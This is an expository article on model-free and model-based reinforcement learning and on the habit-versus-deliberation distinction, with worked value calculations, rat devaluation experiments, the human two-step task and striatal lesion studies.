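# Habit, deliberation and response to reasons in reinforcement-learning agents

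## Two ways of learning which action to take

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its own actions, as when a program improves at backgammon by playing against itself. Its algorithms fall into two broad groups. Model-free algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and choose by looking up these estimates. Model-based algorithms predict what each action would lead to and compare the predictions. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used this division to explain the older distinction between habit and deliberation in animals and people, and some philosophers have used it to ask whether an artificial agent can act for reasons.

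### Terms and notation

The agent is whatever learns and decides. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes the environment as everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will, which often includes parts of its own body. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, as far as the agent can register it, such as the position of the pieces on a board or a rat's place in a maze. An action is anything the agent can choose to do in that state.

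The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent, and it sets the goal of the agent's learning. For an artificial agent, a designer writes the rule. An animal receives no score from outside, so something in the animal has to turn a sensation, such as the taste of an apple, into a reward. Haas assumes that minds do this below the level of awareness and leaves open how. Because the reward is assigned inside the animal, the same food can be worth a lot to a hungry animal and nothing to a full one.

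A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a situation or an action, and it can differ from immediate reward. In Haas's example of making coffee, grinding the beans isn't enjoyable in itself, so its immediate reward is about zero, but its value is high because it leads to coffee.

In symbols, s stands for a state, a for an action, r for the reward that follows and s′ for the next state. The policy is π(a|s), the probability of choosing a in s. Most formulas count later rewards for less than early ones, by means of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The total that the agent tries to make large is then

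r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts as 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q values can act well without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest value. Both methods below estimate Q on the assumption that the agent will choose the best available action at every later step, but they differ in how they produce the estimate.

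### Learning values from experience

The best-known model-free rule is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each action the agent revises one stored number:

Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) on the right is the old estimate for the action just taken, and r is the reward that followed. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in the new state s′. Discounting that value by γ and adding the reward gives r + γ max Q(s′,a′), a new estimate of what the action was worth. The bracket is this new estimate minus the old one. It is called the reward prediction error, and it is positive when the outcome was better than the agent expected and negative when it was worse. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate. At α = 1 the new estimate replaces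 the old one completely, and at α = 0.1 the stored value moves a tenth of the distance.

The rule corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Haas gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90% on Monday and at 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can lower the Monday estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday. In the same way, value can spread backwards from a reward to the actions that lead up to it, one step per experience.

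The agent looks up the stored action values for its current state and takes the action with the highest one, usually with an occasional random choice so that it keeps sampling the alternatives. Some model-free methods skip values and adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable after good results. Either way, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* notes, the strategy contains no representation of the environment's causal structure. The agent has no record of which state follows which action or what reward each state holds.

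### Calculating values from a model

A model-based agent keeps those two records. The first, P(s′|s,a), is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The second, R(s,a,s′), is the reward the agent expects from that step. From the two it can calculate the value of an action without having a stored value for it:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sign Σ means a sum over every possible next state s′. For each one, the agent adds the expected reward to the discounted value of the best action from there, then multiplies the total by the probability of that state. The agent calculates the values on the right in the same way, one step further ahead each time, until the imagined future ends or it stops looking. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, picture the result as a tree with the current state at its root and possible futures as its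 branches.

The tree grows quickly. With three actions at each step, there are nine two-step sequences and 59,049 ten-step sequences, even if each action has only one possible outcome. A planner therefore uses time and working memory for every decision, while a model-free agent needs many trials before its stored numbers are useful. Dolan and Dayan describe the model-free agent as replacing computation with memory.

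### Food on the left, water on the right

Suppose a hungry animal stands at a junction where a left turn leads to food worth 10 to it and a right turn leads to water worth 4. The trip ends there, so there are no later rewards to add. After enough trips, the model-free learner has stored Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 4. The planner has stored where each turn leads and what the food and water are worth, and it calculates the same two values. Both animals turn left, so an observer could not tell them apart.

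Now each animal eats its fill somewhere else, so food is worth 0 to it. On its next visit to the junction, the planner looks up where left leads, finds food, and compares the food's current value of 0 with the value of 4 for turning right. It turns right at once, although turning left has never ended badly for it.

The model-free learner still has a stored value of 10 for left, so it turns left and reaches food that is now worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value falls to 10 + 0.5(0 − 10) = 5. That is still more than the value of 4 for right, so the learner turns left again, and the value for left falls to 5 + 0.5(0 − 5) = 2.5. The learner now prefers right. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to turn left nine times before its preference changed.

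Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain why using the stored number more cleverly would not help. A stored value is a sum of expected rewards, and the learner keeps only the total, not how much each reward contributed. Suppose going left led to food seven times in ten and to water the other three, with food worth 10 when hungry and 0 when full, and water worth 4 in both cases. The planner would calculate 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 while hungry and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 when full. A model-free learner trained while hungry would have stored about 8.2 and could not tell that 7 of it came from food.

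The delay grows when the affected choice lies further from the reward. Put a door before the junction, where the animal can either go in or stay in a nest worth 5, and let γ be 0.9. While the animal is hungry, going in is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Once it is full, going in is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it should stay in the nest, and the planner does. The model-free learner, again with a learning rate of 0.5, goes in four more times:

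| Trip | Stored value of going in, updated at the junction | Turn taken | Stored value of that turn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | left | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | left | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | left | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.18 | right | 4 |
| 4 | 4.39 | right | 4 |

On the first trip, the value of going in does not change, because the junction still has its old value when the animal arrives there. The value of going in can fall only after the junction's value has fallen.

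A model-free learner can fail to notice when another option becomes better. If the animal at the junction were still hungry but had become so thirsty that water was worth 20, turning left would still yield a reward of 10, so there would be no prediction error. The learner would discover the better option only by turning right at random. The planner would turn right immediately, provided its model was correct. If someone had moved the water without the planner's knowledge, it would go to the wrong place.

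The example assumes that the model-free learner's states include its place in the maze but not its hunger. If they included hunger too, and the agent had learned the maze both hungry and full, it would have separate action values for each condition and would turn right when full just by looking them up. An immediate switch is therefore evidence of planning only if the agent has had no earlier chance to learn which actions bring reward in the new condition.

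### Habitual and deliberative control

Psychologists had a similar distinction before they had these algorithms. In 1985 Anthony Dickinson, who studied lever pressing in rats, gave it the form that much later research has used. Under deliberative control, which psychologists call goal-directed, an action depends on its expected outcome and on what that outcome is worth now. Dolan and Dayan split this definition into two criteria. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences, and the animal must want the outcome when it chooses. Under habitual control, the situation triggers a response that past reward has strengthened, whatever the outcome is now worth. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the outcome less attractive and checking whether the animal immediately performs the action less often.

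The technical sense of "habit" is narrower than the ordinary one. Someone who cycles the same route to work every morning has a habit in the ordinary sense, but if they take the route because it is the quickest and would change it if the bridge closed, the choice is under deliberative control. Drummond and Niv give an example of a habit in the technical sense, in which a driver who has recently moved house is deep in conversation with a passenger and turns towards the old address. The driver knows where home is, but this knowledge does not affect the turn. "Habitual" and "deliberative" therefore describe the process behind an action on a given occasion, and either process can produce the same movement.

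The two algorithms parallel goal-directed and habitual action. The planner at the junction meets both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria, while the model-free learner keeps turning left for food it does not want. According to Drummond and Niv, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues first proposed that model-based learning underlies deliberative control and model-free learning underlies habit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues place this proposal in a longer exchange, in which reinforcement learning drew on animal research and researchers then adapted its ideas to give a working definition of the distinction between habitual and goal-directed action.

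The match between habits and model-free learning is a hypothesis about mechanism, and observing similar behaviour does not establish it. An animal that keeps pressing a lever for unwanted food shows that the food's current worth is not controlling the press. A Q-learner would behave that way, but so would an animal in which repetition alone had tied the response to the situation, without any estimate of reward. The second possibility is closer to the original idea of a habit. In the theory of the early twentieth-century psychologist Edward Thorndike, reward strengthens the link between stimulus and response but, as Drummond and Niv note, is not part of what the animal learns. A Q-learner, by contrast, learns to expect reward. The two accounts therefore differ about an action that an animal has performed often for little reward. Repetition would make the action a strong habit, while a Q-learner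 would give it a low value and drop it as soon as a better option appeared.

These two algorithms are not the only possibilities. Drummond and Niv mention a third, in which the agent recalls a single past episode that went well and repeats what it did then. This would suit a task the agent has met only a few times. Dolan and Dayan treat model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum.

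### System 1 and System 2

Reviews routinely match these two contrasts with a third, which comes from dual-process theories of thought: System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and effortful. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* relates model-free learning to an impulsive System 1 and model-based decisions to a deliberative System 2, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* does the same. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* also compares the pairs, but calls the similarity superficial.

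That description is better because the three contrasts answer different questions. Model-free and model-based control are kinds of computation, and we can tell which one an agent uses by finding out what it stores and how it uses what it stores. Habitual and deliberative control differ in what an action depends on, which behavioural experiments can reveal without showing the computation. System 1 and System 2 differ in speed, effort and automaticity. Long division is slow and effortful, but it doesn't involve comparing the outcomes of possible actions. A chess program can plan quickly, searching a million positions in a second. A person asked which of two cities is larger may quickly pick the one whose name is familiar, even if nobody has ever rewarded them for giving that answer.

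*Dual-process theories and consciousness* distinguishes the two types of thinking in yet another way. It holds that both work on conscious representations, the first using cues and rules of thumb and the second using general-purpose reasoning that mostly goes one step at a time. The Q-learning rule doesn't require conscious representations, so on this account even the "fast" type of thinking involves more than looking up stored values.

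### Model-free training and model-free choice

"Model-free" is ambiguous, because it can describe either how an agent acquired its policy or how it computes its choice. The learner in the junction example is model-free in both senses, since it stores values from experience and then looks them up. But an agent can also be model-free in either sense without being model-free in the other.

An agent can use a model in training without using it to choose actions. In a design called Dyna, the agent learns a model from experience and, between actions, uses it to imagine steps, applying the Q-learning rule to each as if it had really happened. Suppose the animal at the junction can do this. After its large meal, its model lists food as worth 0. While resting, it imagines turning left twice, and the stored value of that turn falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. On its next real visit, it only looks up the stored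 values of the two turns, but it turns right, as a planner would.

The reverse case is an agent that learns from reward alone but comes to look ahead when it chooses an action. A large neural network can carry out many kinds of computation, and the training rule does not dictate which ones it uses to get from input to action. If predicting the results of actions earns more reward, training may favour a network that does so, even though no programmer supplied a model or a planning procedure. Researchers have to test whether this happens in practice, because they cannot infer it from the name of the training algorithm.

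Discussions of artificial agents often confuse the two senses. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether the goal-directedness that worries AI safety researchers just means using a model. It starts from an example by the researcher Rohin Shah, in which two agents play tic-tac-toe identically. One searches through the possible moves and replies, while the other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. Only the first seems driven by a goal. A reply to the post objects that powerful model-free systems usually seem goal-directed too. It cites OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, with its search switched off.

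AlphaZero fits the label in only one of the two senses. Without search, it picks a move in a single pass through its network, with no explicit planning procedure. But it learned to pick those moves by training on the results of a search that used the rules of the game as its model. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, by contrast, were trained without an explicit model of the game, but this doesn't settle what their networks compute during play. The objection shows that behaviour can look purposeful when no one has built in a planner, but it cannot show that planning is absent.

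A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The well-fed animal has a normative reason to turn right, because the food on the left is no longer worth anything to it. The planner turns right as the result of a calculation that uses the food's current value, while the model-free learner turns right once a stored number has fallen far enough. Does either animal turn right because of the reason, or do both merely act in agreement with it?

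## Behavioural tests for habit and deliberation

To answer that question for a real animal, we first have to know how it chose, but nobody can watch an animal look up a value or predict an outcome. Psychologists instead change one fact that matters to the choice, such as what the food is worth, and see whether the animal's behaviour changes at once.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's actions depend on the current value of their outcome. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Next, away from the lever, the researchers reduce the pellets' value to the rat. They either let it eat pellets until it wants no more, or let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it learns to avoid them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. A control group gets the same training,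 but its pellets keep their value. If the first group presses less than the controls, its rats must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their lower value.

The lever delivers no pellets during the final stage. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, explains that this makes the test a measure of what the rats have already learned. If pellets still arrived, a model-free rat would get something unpleasant after each press, and its stored value for pressing would fall, just as the value of turning left fell for the learner at the junction. It would soon behave like a planner. Even without pellets, the rats still learn that pressing no longer produces them, and gradually slow down. But this happens in both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

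*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) used a stricter control. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a second food whatever they did. The researchers then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. All the rats had therefore been ill and developed an aversion, but only those averse to the earned food had a reason to stop pressing. Those rats pressed less than the others. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that their pressing seemed to be "controlled by knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal".

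But these rats did not stop pressing altogether. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, points out that if the pressing was a habit, devaluation should not have reduced it, and if it was deliberate, none should have remained. The slides give the same explanation as Dickinson, that both processes contribute to the action and devaluation removes only the deliberative contribution. Looking back in 2016, Dickinson called it speculation to attribute the remaining presses to habit. A rat might also keep pressing because its aversion is incomplete, or because it is exploring a cage with little else in it.

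A 1980 experiment by Christopher Adams gives stronger evidence of habit, because it also checked whether the rats had learned to dislike the food. Nelson reports that over five days the rats had one session in which every lever press earned a sucrose pellet and four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute. Adams then paired the pellets with illness. In the test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the controls. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. They had learned to dislike the pellets, but the dislike did not affect their pressing until the pellets reappeared.

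Adams compared short and long training in 1982. Some rats earned 100 pellets, one for each press, and others earned 500. After devaluation, the 100-pellet rats pressed less than their controls, while the 500-pellet rats pressed about as much as theirs. This result became the standard evidence that practice can turn a deliberate action into a habit.

The number of rewards cannot be the whole explanation. At one pellet a minute, the rats of 1980 would have earned about 120 pellets in their four half-hour sessions, far closer to 100 than to 500, yet they behaved like the rats with long training. Their schedule may explain this. When pellets become available after a certain time, pressing faster earns almost nothing extra, whereas if each pellet requires a certain number of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance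 Between Goals and Habits*, note that time-based schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation. Nelson trained rats on both kinds of schedule and found that habits developed as the rate of pressing became stable. When a change in the schedule or reward size disrupted that rate, even rats with long training responded to devaluation again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every repetition simply strengthens the response.

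### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. In contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before, but it now comes whether or not the animal acts.

Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever, and none otherwise. The researchers then add free food in 5% of the seconds in which it does not press. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but the rat would now get just as much without pressing. A rat that knows what difference its pressing makes should stop. A link of the kind Thorndike described, between the sight of the lever and the press, would keep getting stronger because food still follows the press. In a harsher version, called an omission schedule, food arrives only while the rat refrains from pressing, and each press cancels or delays the next delivery. Nelson notes that this can sharply reduce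 pressing in some circumstances. Rats with long training tend to be less sensitive to these changes and to devaluation.

This test is weaker evidence about the underlying computation than devaluation is, because food keeps arriving while it runs. A Q-learner would eventually store the same value for not pressing as for pressing, so it would also lose its preference for the lever, differing from a planner only in how quickly it did so. Free food also makes the rat less hungry, which could itself reduce pressing. Researchers can control for this by training two actions that earn different foods and giving away only one of the foods. Lower hunger should then reduce both actions, while knowledge of what each action achieves should reduce only the one that earns the free food.

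The contingency between press and food also suggests why long training might produce habits. Dickinson has argued that an animal pressing at a high, constant rate rarely experiences what happens when it does not press, so it stops receiving evidence that the food depends on pressing, and its knowledge of the connection fades. This fits Nelson's finding about stable rates. De Wit and colleagues mention another result that fits: rats trained with a choice between two responses remain deliberative even after long training, since they regularly leave one response alone while making the other.

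### The two-step task

An outcome devaluation test yields little data per animal because it depends on a surprise and has to end before the animal learns much from the absence of food. The two-step task instead produces a small change of value on every trial. It has two stages and is designed to show whether a person uses knowledge of where each choice usually leads. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 people, who each played 201 trials for money.

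On each trial the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen the other 30%. For B the probabilities are reversed. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the player picks one and either wins money or gets nothing. The 70/30 probabilities never change, but the chance of winning with each of the four second-stage symbols drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning which is best.

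Now suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen, which is rare after A, and wins. Let a win count as 1, let every option have had a value of 0.5 before this trial, and let the learning rate be 0.4. The win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.5 + 0.4(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice raises the value of A to 0.7 in the same way. B is still at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again. A model-based learner works out where each symbol is likely to lead:

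A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

It switches to B, because B is the better way back to the blue screen. The same calculation for the other three kinds of trial gives these predictions for the next first choice:

| What happened after the first choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | repeats | repeats |
| Rare screen, win | repeats | switches |
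| Usual screen, no win | switches | switches |
| Rare screen, no win | switches | repeats |

The model-free column assumes that the win immediately affects the value of A. Under the basic Q-learning rule, A would be updated as soon as the blue screen appeared, using the screen's old value, so the win would affect A only on a later visit. The learner in Daw and colleagues' analysis therefore has an extra parameter, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, which sets how much the final reward directly affects the value of the first choice. The update uses only the stored value of the second stage when λ is 0 and only the final reward when λ is 1. The median estimate for the players was 0.57.

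The players' choices mixed the patterns in the two columns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as in the model-free column, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as in the model-based one. The first effect was clear in 14 of the 17 players, the second in 10, and both in seven. The players also tended to repeat their first choice from the previous trial whether or not it had won. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that uses a weighted sum of the model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based, and the combined model explained the choices better than either method alone. Because the analysis assumed that each player's weights stayed the same throughout, it cannot distinguish blending the two values on every trial from planning on only some trials.

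*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers a rival explanation for the model-free part of the pattern. A player might treat "A, then the left-hand symbol" as a single unit and plan in such units. A win would then make the whole unit more attractive, so the player would start it again even if the win followed a rare transition, without storing a value for A alone.

### Comparing two-step scores with devaluation

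If model-based calculation underlies deliberative control and model-free learning underlies habit, a person's scores on the two-step task should predict their behaviour in a devaluation test. People with high model-based scores should stop working for a devalued outcome, and those with high model-free scores should keep working for it.

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave both tests to 18 men, 13 of whom provided usable results on both. In the devaluation test, the men chose between symbols that delivered chocolate milk or tomato juice through a tube. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until it became unpleasant, and chose again without receiving either drink. Men with higher model-based scores shifted their choices further away from the symbol for the devalued drink. The rank correlation was 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement), though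 with 13 people the true figure could be much lower. Model-free scores showed no relation to this shift.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, built devaluation into the two-step task. Ninety people played two versions side by side online, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the players learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. From then on, they could no longer see the results of their choices. The sensible response was to stop playing for the worthless coins and save the cent. Many players did so, but many others kept playing both games equally. Players' model-based scores from the earlier trials helped predict which they would do, but their model-free scores did not.

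Confusion about the coins does not seem to explain this, because when the players could collect coins freely for four seconds, they took on average 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 worthless ones. But the first experiment had another weakness, since players could tell from the colour of the screen's border which coins were on offer and refuse the worthless game without using anything they had learned about the symbols. A second experiment, with 95 new people, put both kinds of coin in one game, so that players had to avoid the symbol that usually led to the worthless kind, and it gave the same result.

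A third comparison found a weaker link. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, used a fast test in which people saw closed boxes and had to press a key if the contents were valuable and hold back if the contents had lost their value. Among 25 people, performance had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the model-based score, and a straight-line fit accounted for only 5.5% of the variation. Visual memory seemed to explain part of the connection. People with higher model-based scores responded more often to the valuable boxes but did not make significantly fewer mistaken presses for the worthless ones, so the score had little to do with resisting a habit in this test.

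Together, the three comparisons support the link between model-based calculation and deliberative control, though its strength is uncertain. They do not support the link between model-free learning and habit. This may be because devaluation tests on people mostly measure how well they deliberate and barely detect differences in habit, or because habits do not consist of stored reward values. The data also do not support the alternative theory, in which repetition alone ties a response to a situation. In the second experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people who tended to repeat their choices regardless of reward were more sensitive to devaluation, not less. But a tendency to repeat choices within one session may have little in common with a habit built up over months.

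### Agents that look like planners

A model-free learner whose states include its own hunger can come to look like a planner at the junction. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free learners can also look like planners in the two-step task.

One of their agents includes the result of the previous trial in its current state. It distinguishes four situations, according to which screen it last reached and whether it won there, and learns separate values for A and B in each. With enough practice, it chooses A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a loss on pink or a win on blue. If it chooses A, lands on blue and wins, for example, it then chooses B, as a planner would. These four rules reproduce the entire model-based column of the table, but the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. It chooses B after a win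 on blue because it has learned that B tends to be rewarded in that situation. Another of their agents estimates which screen currently gives more reward and stores a response for each possibility. Its choices look even more like a planner's.

The original task offers little reward for planning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, a difference well within chance. Choosing at random would win on 50%. In a simplified version with larger differences between good and bad options, which would suit animals better, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. In this version, however, even the simple model-free learner appears to use the transition probabilities if researchers look only at whether it repeats its last choice, so they need a corrected analysis. Even after the correction, the agent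 with the four rules still looks like a planner.

This is a greater worry for animals that practise for thousands of trials than for people who play 200 after hearing how the task works. The results of Gillan and colleagues also suggest that it doesn't fully explain human scores. In their study, people with higher model-based scores were more likely to avoid coins that had become worthless because the container was full. An agent with the four rules has no rule for a full container, so if high scores came only from such rules, they should not have predicted who would avoid those coins.

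People can also get low scores for reasons unrelated to planning. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* (Kastner, Yokota and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two-step data from a large group of people who had also answered psychiatric questionnaires. The usual analysis had found that more compulsive people planned less. Kastner and colleagues instead searched every sequence of up to four choices and found that the frequency of 31 of the 408 sequences correlated with compulsivity. Many contained a choice that neither strategy predicts, in which the player chooses A, reaches the usual screen, wins, and then chooses B. They then simulated players who differed only in how often they made such choices, not in how much they planned. Fitting the standard model to these players still produced a significant link between compulsivity and weaker planning in 86% of the simulations.

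That result also affects the comparisons with devaluation. Someone who pays little attention will make more unexplained choices, which can lower the model-based score, and may also fail to notice that an outcome has lost its value. Such people could account for part of the correlation between the tests. Gillan and colleagues found that failures to understand the instructions did not explain their result, but a participant can understand the instructions and still pay little attention during the 200 trials.

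### The successor representation

An agent can also pass a devaluation test by storing where its actions lead over the long run, without imagining the steps when it chooses. Peter Dayan proposed this method, the successor representation, in 1993. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state, with distant visits counting for less. It keeps a separate list of what each state is currently worth. To value an action, it multiplies the two and adds up the results:

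Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′)R(s′)

M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. The agent can learn M much as a Q-learner learns values, except that it predicts visits instead of reward.

One animal chooses between a nest worth 5 and a door that leads to the junction. While hungry, it always turns left at the junction, toward the food, so it stores 0.9 expected visits to the food and none to the water for going through the door. When food is worth 10, going through the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. After a large meal elsewhere, food is worth 0, so going through the door is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. The animal switches to staying in the nest immediately, whereas the model-free learner went through the door four more times.

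The calculation is slightly wrong because the stored visits are based on the animal's past behaviour, which was always to turn left. A full animal could go in and turn right for water, which makes going in worth 3.6. The error doesn't change the choice when the nest is worth 5. If the nest were worth only 2, the planner would go in, but the animal with the successor representation would wrongly stay where it was.

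A change of route causes a more serious failure. Suppose the animal is hungry again and someone rebuilds the maze so that both turns lead to water. The animal learns this by starting at the junction a few times, without going through the door. Back at the door, the planner knows that the door leads to the junction and that the junction now leads only to water, so it values going in at 3.6 and stays in the nest. The animal with the successor representation still stores 0.9 visits to the food for going in, so it calculates a value of 9 and goes in. It has to walk from the door to the junction again before the stored 0.9 can change.

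An ordinary devaluation test therefore cannot distinguish the successor representation from planning. Neither can the two-step task, since an agent that had stored how often A and B lead to each screen would arrive at the same 0.56 and 0.64. A test that distinguishes them has to change the routes and keep the rewards the same. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people with both kinds of change and found that they adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. People still adjusted somewhat to changed routes, which they could not have done using the successor representation alone, so they may combine it with planning.

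This matters for the definition of deliberative control because, at the junction, an agent that uses the successor representation meets both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria without working through any sequence of future steps.

### Failed attempts to induce habits in people

Rats with enough training will keep working for food they no longer want. For years, the evidence for the same effect in people came from a single experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people, in a brain scanner, to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

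In five experiments between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through longer training. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure outside a scanner.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
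| Pressing keys for coins, with a fast test | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants then cut their responses to the cue for that wrist by 74% on average and their responses to the other cue by 2%, with no significant difference between the training groups. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the group with the most training was no less flexible than the group with the least. For the coins and both snack experiments, a Bayesian comparison favoured the absence of a training effect by about four to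 one, which is moderate evidence.

The participants still responded to some extent for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments. This could be habit, as with Dickinson's rats, but more practice did not increase the responding. In Amsterdam, people with three days of training were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to, so the action may have come to feel more automatic even though it still depended on the snack's value.

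De Wit and colleagues discuss several reasons why their snack experiments might have produced different results from Tricomi's. Tricomi's participants were in a scanner, where the noise and perhaps stress could have weakened deliberation. De Wit's participants were also told every day that they need not press for a snack they no longer wanted. Tricomi's were told only on the first day, which was the day of the test for her one-day group and two days before it for her three-day group. The difference between her groups might therefore reflect how recently they had heard the instruction, though de Wit and colleagues suspect that this detail is minor. They also suggest that three days may be too short to form a habit, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

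Later experiments suggest that people can acquire habits in the laboratory and then override them. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. After several days of practice, people who had to respond very quickly often pressed the old key, but given slightly more time they pressed the new one. Unlike a devaluation test, this test changes the correct response rather than the value of the outcome, but it shows how an ordinary test, which gives people time to think, could miss a habit.

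In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues ran a larger devaluation study in four laboratories, varying the amount of training under a preregistered plan. They found no overall effect of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who felt less stressed became more habitual with practice, while those who felt more stressed were habitual from the start. This pattern needs a fresh test because it emerged only after the main analysis found no effect.

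Evidence for habits is easier to find outside the laboratory. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. The familiar place seems to have triggered the eating, even though the popcorn was no longer worth much.

The failed experiments also affect what researchers can conclude about psychiatric conditions. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes. This could be because their habits are unusually strong, as many researchers have concluded, or because their deliberation is too weak to override a habit. The devaluation test gives the same result in both cases. De Wit and colleagues favour weak deliberation, because practice changes the test's results so little in healthy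 people. Researchers have turned to brain measurements to separate the two explanations.

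## What brain studies show about the two systems

If habitual and deliberative control depend on different parts of the brain, researchers can tell them apart by disabling one part and testing what the animal can still do.

### Brain damage in rats

Most of these experiments concern the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and the areas of frontal cortex that send signals to it. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum in some rats and the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum in others. They then trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose on a time-based schedule, which encourages habits, and devalued the sucrose by pairing it with illness. In 2005 Yin and colleagues damaged the rear of the dorsomedial striatum in rats that earned two foods with two different actions, training that normally keeps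 rats deliberative.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported a similar experiment on frontal cortex in 2003. They damaged either the prelimbic cortex or the neighbouring infralimbic cortex, and tested the rats after short and long training. In all these experiments, the researchers measured whether the rats pressed less for a devalued food.

| Damaged area | Training | Intact rats | Rats with the damage |
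|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum | Habit-forming schedule | Kept pressing | Pressed less |
| Rear dorsomedial striatum | Two actions, two foods | Pressed less | Kept pressing |
| Infralimbic cortex | Long | Kept pressing | Pressed less |
| Prelimbic cortex | Short | Pressed less | Kept pressing |

Damage to neighbouring areas changed the rats' behaviour in opposite directions, so a general problem such as poor memory or low motivation could not explain these results. Later experiments also support the dorsolateral result. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) lists several in which rodents stayed sensitive to devaluation when researchers disrupted this area.

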